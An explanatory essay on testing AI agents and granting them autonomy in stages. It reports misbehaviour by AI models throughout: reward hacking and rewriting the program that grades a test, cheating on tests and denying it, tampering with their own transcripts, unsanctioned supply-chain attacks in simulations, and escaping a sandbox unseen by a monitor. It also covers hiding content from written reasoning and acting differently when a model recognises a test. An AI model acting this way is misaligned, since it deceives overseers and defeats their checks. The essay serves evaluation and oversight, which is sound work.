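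These ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from general capability scores, not from METR's own measurements of those models. Employees may also ask for things that no agent could do, which would lower the internal figures. Naam discusses both objections. Even if his ratios were five times too high, agents' horizons would still be six to eight times shorter inside these companies than on the benchmark.

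Measuring a time horizon does have the advantage of testing a whole agent with tools, so the agent may do something unexpected during the test. METR's reviewers look for one kind of unexpected behaviour, reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score in a way that the task's author didn't intend. They check suspicious runs by hand and correct the scores. That is the right way to measure a time horizon, but the corrected figure doesn't show what the agent did. If the office manager's assistant "completes" a filing test by changing the program that marks it, for example, she may learn more from that run than from the score.

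### Ability profiles

The office manager can't learn from a time horizon which two-hour tasks her assistant will always fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict success from what each task requires.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of a demand such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. The levels run from 0 to 5 and beyond. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question in a large collection. The researchers then give the questions to the model they want to test and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The tested model's ability for each demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, they train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a new question's demands whether the tested model will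 answer it correctly.

Three of the scales might look like this for the office assistant:

| | Attention | Reasoning with numbers | Knowledge of accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's ability | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Demands of adding up a month's spending | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Demands of finding fraudulent invoices among 3,000 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The assistant should manage the first job easily but will probably fail the second, mainly because that job requires so much attention. Smaller batches might therefore help more than a model with more accounting knowledge.

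Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the assessor's predictions were right about 88% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. Stronger evidence is that the assessor beat programs that made predictions from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Operators also need predictions about unfamiliar tasks when they give an agent a new kind of work.

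The profiles also showed that some benchmark names are misleading. One set of civil service examination questions was supposed to measure logical reasoning, but it also required specialist knowledge and the ability to judge what one does and doesn't know, so its score didn't measure logic alone.

The demands of a task stay the same when the supplier replaces the model, so in principle the office manager could have her firm's tasks rated once, and the supplier could run the standard questions on each new model and send her its profile. She would then have a prediction for every task before she had seen the new model do any work.

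But the published results concern questions that models answer in text, and tools change what a task demands. Adding up 3,000 numbers in text takes a lot of attention, whereas an agent that can run code only has to write a short program. To rate a task for an agent, the rater has to know how the agent will do it. The rater won't have thought of unplanned uses of a tool, so the predictions would tend to be wrong in the cases that would surprise an operator most.

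Errors also add up over a long task. If the assessor correctly predicts a 98% chance of success on each of thirty independent steps, the agent has about a 55% chance of completing all thirty without an error. Its chance of completing the task could be higher, since agents often notice and fix their mistakes, but a profile made from single questions doesn't measure that ability.

### Having one model explore another

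Time horizons and ability profiles both need people to choose the tasks. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) have a second model, the profiler, write new ones. (Elicitation here means drawing out revealing tasks, not improving the conditions of a test.)

The procedure starts with an existing benchmark and a written description of what counts as a suitable question. The target model answers the benchmark, and the researchers save its answers and written reasoning. The profiler then reads a group of these answers, marked right or wrong, suggests a weakness that might explain the errors, and writes a new question to test the idea. The researchers keep a question only if the target gets it wrong, a judge model accepts it as valid, and it differs enough from the others. A program then groups these questions and describes each group in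 ordinary language.

Suppose the assistant has wrongly filed two invoices that contained a correction further down. The profiler might test whether the assistant uses the first figure it reads by writing more invoices with corrections in various places. If the assistant kept failing, the office manager would receive a description such as "overlooks amounts that the supplier corrects later in the document".

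Brown and colleagues found hundreds of such weaknesses, compared with fewer than ten in similar earlier work. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to accept false statements if a question repeated them. When the target was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 as the profiler produced forecasting questions with an average inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. A search may therefore find nothing only because the profiler was weak.

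Letting the profiler read the target's reasoning made its legal questions harder, but not its questions about politeness or common misconceptions. Weaker models usually also failed questions written for a strong model, so a supplier could pass on questions from one search to customers who use a smaller model.

Brown and colleagues note that expert questions for advanced models can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Questions generated automatically should be far cheaper. If the profiler, target and judge together need 20 calls for each question they keep, at one cent a call, 160 questions cost $32. Exploring an agent's behaviour costs more because each invented task needs a whole run. AISI reported an average cost of $10 for a long run on hacking tasks, and at that price a thousand tasks would cost $10,000. A twelve-person firm probably wouldn't pay that, though a supplier easily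 could.

Task elicitation looks for failures, which is a more basic limit for someone worried about capability surprises. If the target unexpectedly succeeds, the procedure discards the question.

*Automated Capability Discovery* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) records successes as well as failures. One model, called the scientist, proposes a kind of task and writes a short program with the instructions and a way to score the answer. The subject, which may be a copy of the same model, attempts the task several times. The scientist then uses earlier tasks and their results to propose new ones that are meant to be interestingly different. A program groups the tasks into areas of ability and weakness. Lu and colleagues used models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to generate thousands of tasks, and found dozens of such areas. People who reviewed a sample of the automatic scores mostly agreed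 with them.

### Whether exploration would find an unplanned use of a tool

Both groups of researchers explored models that answer in text. To find out that an office assistant can issue a payment using a password left in an old document, an explorer would have to test the whole agent, including the code runner and a realistic copy of the shared storage. If the copy left out that document, the explorer couldn't find the problem however many tasks it tried.

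The scoring would also have to change. Suppose the explorer asks the assistant to check whether a supplier has received a payment, and the assistant finds the password, logs in to the accounting service and answers correctly. A program that scores only the answer would record an ordinary success. The explorer would have to compare the tool calls with what the operator expected, or check the effects of those calls, such as a login to an outside service.

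If one invented task in 500 leads to an unplanned use of a tool, a thousand tasks have about an 86% chance of producing at least one example. If the scoring program detects only half the examples, the chance of finding one falls to about 63%. These figures assume that the invented tasks are realistic. The explorer could improve its chances by removing a file or breaking a login before the agent starts, since several of the published incidents began with an obstacle.

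OpenAI's message board would have been harder to discover because it depended on files that one agent left for the next. An explorer that tests one agent at a time and resets everything between runs would never find it, however many tasks it ran.

There is also some evidence that models are still poor at designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new AI evaluations for METR's November update, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. This counts against relying on a model to choose what matters. But METR's researchers were judging whole evaluations, while an explorer can be worth running even if only one of its 500 tasks is useful, provided that task reveals a way to get access to the firm's money.

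An automated search could therefore find some unplanned uses of tools, particularly those that one agent can reach in one run, but none of the results described here show how many. A supplier could measure this by hiding several known routes in a practice office and counting how many the explorer finds, as researchers have done by hiding abilities in models to test elicitation.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

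Once testers have identified a worrying behaviour, they may want to know how often it will occur. A supplier can test thousands of requests, but its customers may send billions, so its tests can easily miss a behaviour that will occur every day.

Some requests are much more likely than others to produce a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific text, testers can calculate p, even when it is tiny, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of that text. For a broader behaviour, they have to run the request many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.

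The method forecasts the highest p that will turn up among n requests. Testers first convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. The method then borrows from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If S(ψ) is the share of requests with scores above ψ, then among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

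where a is negative. Testers estimate a and b from the highest scores in their sample. Among n requests, about one should score above the level at which S(ψ) is 1/n, so the forecast for the worst request is

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Every tenfold increase in n raises this score by the same amount. In terms of p, this means that the number of zeros in a chance such as "1 in 1,000,000" shrinks by the same proportion each time. Suppose testers send the assistant emails that ask for a password in different ways. The worst of the first 100 works one time in 1,000,000, and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The zeros have fallen from six to four, or by a third, and the forecast continues at that rate:

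| Emails | Chance that the worst one works | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

According to the forecast, one email in a million may be quite dangerous, but someone who sent each of the 1,000 test emails once would almost certainly see no password and might conclude that the assistant was safe. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing to seek power.

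The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Ordinary customers' requests may, but a thief who rewrites his email after each failure is searching for the worst request and could find it in far fewer than a million attempts.

Agents also make the measurement harder. Whether the assistant sends a password at step thirty depends on what its tools returned at earlier steps, so testers can't calculate the probability just by multiplying the token probabilities in one text. They can repeat whole runs, but they learn very little about a one-in-a-million chance from a hundred runs of the same task. The office manager may not have access to token probabilities anyway.

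The forecast also requires someone to name the behaviour first. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't, but it indicates only how much new behaviour to expect, not what that behaviour will be.

### Measuring consistency

Many failures are common enough to find by running the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures for their four parts of reliability and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and handled 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench. They had tools for tasks such as browsing, running code and changing bookings.

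Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. To measure robustness, they divided the success rate under the changed conditions by the normal success rate. If the assistant files 80% of invoices correctly but only 60% when the office manager words her request differently, it scores 0.75.

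Reliability had improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models had become much more accurate. Most agents coped well with broken tools but were more sensitive to the wording of instructions. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in different orders. This could matter for an operator who has approved an agent after watching it once, because next time the agent may send an email before checking the amount. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to do a task.

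The agents also rated their confidence after each task. Newer models were better calibrated, but an operator can't decide what to check from calibration alone. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the office manager can't tell which 30% went wrong. For that she needs discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure as the chance that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service cases but not on GAIA.

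Their safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violation is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a serious violation in 1% both score 0.99. The office manager would much prefer the first agent if the serious violation is paying the wrong account. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and recommend treating it as a separate requirement. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

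An operator can copy much of this procedure, but a small test may overstate her agent's consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on each run should score 0 for consistency. In five runs it can't succeed exactly half the time, and its score averages 0.2. With twenty runs, the average falls to 0.05. The office manager should therefore compare agents only on the same number of runs.

These measures apply to whole agents, but the study used one harness for each benchmark and didn't include attacks. Language models judged the violations against rules the researchers had written in advance, so an agent could score well and still use its code runner in a way that none of the rules covers.

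### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests rely on an agent behaving as it would at work. But a model may notice signs that the situation is artificial, such as invented company names or a password left in a suspiciously convenient place, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of propensity, because a model may be more careful when it suspects that someone is watching. It can also affect capability tests if a model deliberately does badly.

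cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The audit used tools that read a model's internal activity and recorded how often the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

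Without that information, the results are hard to correct. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 43% of them at random. If it misbehaves in 1% of all tests, its true rate is 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%, a modest correction. But it may mostly recognise the tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, since those tend to look contrived. The tests could then miss nearly all of the misbehaviour.

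Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by using copies of real records. They can also check whether the agent behaves differently when they add or remove signs that it is being tested. The office manager has an advantage over a laboratory because her assistant already works with real invoices. If she hides a fake password among them, she should avoid naming the document "test".

Test recognition is also a problem for developers who want to show that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (their acting on goals that people did not intend) is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that the models may recognise tests more often.

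In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

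The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so further evidence might have made the reviewers more or less worried. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report a year earlier, METR (2025) also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory do a significant amount of misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious, but considered this unlikely.

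It is reasonable to be reassured by a model's limited capabilities, but someone has to measure them, and a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers and operators also have to measure them again for each new model, and review any access they granted because they believed capabilities were limited.

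## Trial operation: granting autonomy in steps

A supplier can test a model thoroughly and still know nothing about the office manager's mailbox, or about the password somebody left in her shared storage. To find out how the assistant behaves in her own office, she has to try it there, starting with few permissions and adding more as results come in. She might draw up a plan like this one, with numbers that suit a twelve-person firm (a hospital would need stricter ones):

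| Step | Trials | Pass criterion | Failure rate still plausible after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what each tool can read, change and reach | One attempt at everything the list rules out | Every attempt fails | Not a matter of chance |
| Rehearse in a copy of the office | 100 different tasks | No action outside the list | 3% |
| Set impossible tasks | 60 different tasks | The assistant stops, asks or reports the problem every time | 5% |
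| Let it propose actions without carrying them out | 300 proposals | No serious errors, at most 6 minor ones | 1% serious, 4% minor |
| Allow actions she can undo | 300 tasks, including a month-end | No mistake that she can't undo | 1% |
| Allow emails to known suppliers, with her approval | 300 emails | No serious errors | 1% |
| Repeat after a change of model, harness or tool | The same, or fewer after a small change | The same | The same, or higher with fewer trials |

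Most of the last column comes from the rule of three, and a trial is usually a whole task, not a single action.

### Listing what each tool can reach

For the office assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Tool | Can read | Can change | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every message and attachment | Send, delete, set forwarding rules | Anyone with an email address |
| Shared storage | Every folder open to the firm's account, including salaries | Create, overwrite, delete, share by link | Colleagues, and anyone who has a link |
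| Code runner | Any storage connected to it | Files and installed software | Any website, unless a setting blocks it |

Some of these entries are easy to miss, such as the ability to set a forwarding rule, which lets an assistant pass every later message to an outside address without using the send command again. Noting who else uses each place also helps, since OpenAI's package server became a message board because many agents could leave files on it.

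The office manager shouldn't rely on the settings screen alone. Someone with technical knowledge can write a short script that runs under the assistant's account and tries everything the list rules out, such as opening a website or reading the salary folder. One attempt at each is usually enough, because a block stays in place until someone changes a setting. The script doesn't test what the assistant would do with the permissions it has.

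### Rehearsal and impossible tasks

For the rehearsal, she needs a mailbox that holds old messages but can't send anything outside, a copy of the storage with invented salaries, and a practice version of the accounting service. The copy should be as untidy as the original. Even if she removed every password she found in the real storage, she should leave one in the copy to stand for any she missed. That password should work only on the practice service.

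AISI did something similar on a larger scale before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated the whole environment, so the agent's actions had no effect outside it. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the tests show what the model attempts, and customers would probably see less of it.

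A bad result in a rehearsal is stronger evidence than a good one, partly because the model may recognise that it is working in a copy. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a more general caution that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

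Ordinary tasks also give the assistant little reason to try a workaround, so the office manager can make some of the rehearsal tasks impossible. She might delete the March bank statement and ask for a reconciliation, revoke a login, or ask the assistant to save a table to a read-only folder. The assistant passes if it stops, asks or explains what is missing, and fails if it invents the March figures or puts the table on a public website.

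The agent should also fail the trial if it tries a forbidden route without success. An attempt to use the practice accounting service that gets stuck on the login page looks harmless, but the next model may get past that page. If the office manager counts only successful attempts, she will mistake a lack of skill for a safe habit.

She should judge all this from the record of actions, because an agent's own account may be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

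An operator can learn more about an agent's failure rate from sixty different tasks than from twelve tasks run five times each. Repeated runs of the same task may turn out alike, so those sixty runs may amount to only twelve observations. In that case, even if every run succeeds, a failure rate of up to about 22% remains plausible.

### Proposals, then reversible actions

In the next step, the assistant works with the real mailbox and storage, but the harness holds back any call that would change something and records it as a proposal. These proposals are better evidence of the assistant's first steps than of what it would do next. If it proposes to email a supplier, for example, no reply arrives, so the office manager can't see how it would have handled one. The harness can either end the task at the first proposal or return an invented reply, which makes the trial somewhat artificial again,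 as the rehearsal was.

Reading 300 proposals at one a minute takes five hours, and Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The office manager could catch more errors by deciding what she would do in each case before she looks at the proposal. A colleague can also check her attention by mixing in 20 bad proposals. If she catches 15, she is probably missing about a quarter of the real errors too, and the 1% upper limit on the serious error rate rises to about 1.3%.

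A strict criterion will also reject some good agents. An assistant that makes a serious error once in 1,000 proposals has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 without one. She could instead allow one serious error in 473 proposals, which gives the same protection against a 1% error rate and passes the good assistant about 92% of the time, but she would have to read for nearly three more hours. She should still find out what caused the error, because a wrong payment that any supplier could trigger by email would matter more than other equally rare errors.

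After that, the assistant can carry out actions that she can undo, such as moving files, labelling messages and saving drafts. She has to notice an action in time to undo it. If the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and she looks through the folders every six weeks, some deletions will be permanent before she sees them. She should also restore a few files herself before the step begins, because an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable. Jason Lemkin's coding agent wrongly told him that his database could not be recovered. The step should include a month-end because some of the assistant's work, such as the spending table, comes up only then.

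### Widening permissions

How many trials a new permission needs depends on how often the assistant will use it and how much harm she can bear. If n trials produce no failures, and the assistant will take m such actions a year, the rule of three puts the plausible number of failures at up to 3m/n a year. To keep that number below a limit L, she needs

n = 3m/L

Suppose the assistant will send 5,000 supplier emails a year, and she can accept about one wrong email a week, or 50 a year. She needs 3 × 5,000/50 = 300 trials, which will take about three weeks. But suppose it will also make 600 payments a year, and she can accept one wrong payment in ten years, so L is 0.1. She then needs 3 × 600/0.1 = 18,000 trials, which would take thirty years.

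No trial she could realistically run would justify letting the assistant make payments alone. She can instead limit the damage by asking the bank to accept only payees she has approved and to set a low daily maximum. The bank enforces these limits however the assistant behaves, so they still hold after the supplier changes the model.

Adding a tool changes the list of what the assistant can reach, so she has to redo the list and every step after it. If she changes only the model, she can keep the list but has to repeat all the later steps. After a small change to the harness, such as a higher step limit, she might repeat only the rehearsal and the impossible tasks, provided she has written down which model, harness and tools each earlier result applied to.

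### Levels of autonomy and certificates

Permissions determine what the assistant can touch. How often it has to involve a person is a separate choice, and Feng and colleagues divide it into five levels according to the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | She sorts the invoices and asks for a summary of one |
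| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | She files the foreign invoices while the assistant files the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The assistant asks which costs to group together, then makes the table |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions | The assistant writes to suppliers but asks before agreeing to new terms |
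| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The assistant agrees to the terms, and she reads about it later |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 2, when the agent meets an article behind a paywall, it leaves the user to decide what to do. At level 5, the agent keeps trying solutions to an obstacle until one works, or changes its approach to avoid it. In the incidents of summer 2026, such persistence often led agents to use their tools in unplanned ways. For an operator worried about unexpected capabilities, moving from level 4 to level 5 is therefore riskier than a one-level increase might seem.

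Level 4 has problems that Feng and colleagues leave as open questions. Users may approve actions without reading them, and an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. The assistant may treat logging in to the accounting service to check a balance as a routine lookup. The office manager can have the harness stop certain kinds of action, so that the model doesn't have to make that judgement. She can also set filing at level 5 and supplier emails at level 4.

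The same paper proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as AISI, METR or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quick after a minor update.

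Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks without help. If its success rate is below a threshold T, the testers let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. They don't say what T should be. Testers could also confuse weakness with restraint, because an agent that needs a person's help to succeed may still act without permission when nobody is there.

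A certificate would spare small firms work that they are poorly equipped to do. But it would apply to the environment it specifies, and an outside body is unlikely to have tested the assistant with the office manager's storage and everything her colleagues have saved there. She would still need her own list and at least a short rehearsal. The certificates are only a proposal, and Feng and colleagues report no trial of them.

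### The comparison with flight testing

Engineers who test a new aircraft usually begin well inside the range of speeds and altitudes they expect it to handle. They compare the measurements with their predictions, then widen the range a little and fly again. The steps for the office assistant follow the same approach.

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes testing uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent's only task was to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on the map, deciding which way to turn to stay there. An expert was on call. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, Search ordered it onto a heading the team had already planned, to reduce the risk of a collision.

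Before each step, the office manager can decide how she will stop the assistant, for example by suspending its account, and test this once to make sure it also stops any program the assistant has left running.

But tools don't fall on a scale as airspeeds do. An aircraft that flies steadily at 400 knots will probably behave much the same at 410, but she can learn little about how the agent will use the code runner from a month of faultless work in the mailbox. She also can't order tasks by how hard they seem to her. Search points out that an agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different kind of mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. She would do better to order the steps by how much harm a mistake would do.

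An airframe also stays the same between flights unless someone modifies it. But according to Search, even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make an error if the latest update contained a bug. An agent may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test, which an aircraft can't do.

Search disagrees with part of the flight-test tradition. His instinct is to stop when a machine surprises him, but he argues that an agent's unexpected behaviour can be correct, and that operators should judge it on its merits. Stopping in combat may mean losing a useful manoeuvre, but the office manager loses very little by pausing a trial for an hour, so she can stop first and judge the behaviour afterwards. If the assistant has found a better way to match payments, she can add it to the list of permitted actions.

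His advice about attention applies more directly. The number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on the task. Search says he could land only one with a joystick, but could potentially manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas. He would rate a task riskier when the operator has little time to give the commands it may need. By that reasoning, an office manager should reduce the assistant's permissions while she is on holiday, even if it has passed every step.

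### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to detect "unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system safely.

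This duty does not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, it starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for amending the Act.

An assistant that files invoices probably falls outside the high-risk class. The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the Commission's draft guidelines as excluding routine, low-impact workplace tools but including those that influence who gets a job, for example by ranking applicants. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the draft. The same model and tools could therefore come under stricter rules if a company set the assistant up to shortlist job candidates.

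Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design and supply their systems. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its wording from before the July 2026 amendments, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article prescribes trial runs. Article 14 is also open to interpretation about which capacities are "relevant", so a provider could describe how accurately its product ranks applicants and never mention that the code runner can open the salary folder.

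### Evidence and costs

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Search compares operators who granted autonomy in steps with those who granted it all at once. A direct test would randomly assign firms to one approach or the other, then count the surprises and the work completed over several months. Without such a comparison, the case for the whole sequence rests mostly on arguments for its separate parts.

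Evidence supports some of those parts. In a simulation before release, AISI found a worrying tendency in GPT-6 Astra, and a simple connection check would have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's four testing incidents. But OpenAI and AISI were running tests when their agents attacked outsiders. A rehearsal can cause the harm it is meant to prevent if the copy has a way out, which is a good reason to check the list first.

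The time lost is easier to estimate. Suppose the list, rehearsal and impossible tasks take a week, the proposals two weeks, the reversible actions four and the emails three, for a total of ten weeks. If the supplier replaces the model every thirteen weeks, the assistant has its full permissions for only three weeks before the office manager starts again. If it saves her four hours a week during the trial and ten hours a week afterwards, she gains 70 hours a quarter, compared with 130 if it had full permissions from the start. She spends about ten of those 70 hours reading proposals and emails. Across many firms, such trials would add to the deployment overhang.

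She can recover much of this time if the supplier keeps the old model available for a while. The old model keeps working with its current permissions, while the new one receives the same tasks and only proposes actions. If the two agree in 270 of 300 cases, she has to read only the other 30. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make, but those existed before the update. It also won't reveal new abilities that none of the 300 tasks requires, so she still needs the rehearsal and the impossible tasks. Software can run most of these tests overnight and pick out the actions that aren't on her list.

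An assistant that can only read public web pages and write summaries for one person hardly needs ten weeks of trials. The more demanding steps make sense where a mistake would reach outsiders, destroy something or cost money.

### What activity logs can still teach

Once the assistant has its permissions, its logs are the easiest way to check whether the trial results still hold. A log may contain both the model's written reasoning and the harness's record of the model's tool calls and their effects. The written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

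One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, while earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis using 37 benchmarks, reached a result in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

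An operator can no longer assume that a moderately difficult plan must leave a written trace. Using a password from an old document would take far less thought than a competition mathematics problem, which some models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Mathematics problems differ greatly from office work, however, and these models may still write down their plans when they use tools.

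AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would do this without being told to. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

Records of actions have limits too. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.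 The monitor caught nearly all the cases in which escaping required the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The most useful logs for the office manager are those that don't depend on the model's explanations. The storage service can record which files the assistant opened, and the network can record which addresses the code runner contacted. She should keep both logs where the assistant can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents had tampered with their own transcripts. A program can compare every entry with her list of what each tool is for. If the code runner contacts the accounting service in October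 and nothing on the list explains why, she has found a possible capability surprise without having to predict it or read the assistant's reasoning.

The comparison works only for effects that look different in the logs. A connection to the firm's usual file-sharing site looks the same whether the assistant is fetching a supplier's catalogue or uploading the client list, unless the log also records how much data went out. An ability the assistant has never used leaves no entry, so she still has to look for it with impossible tasks.
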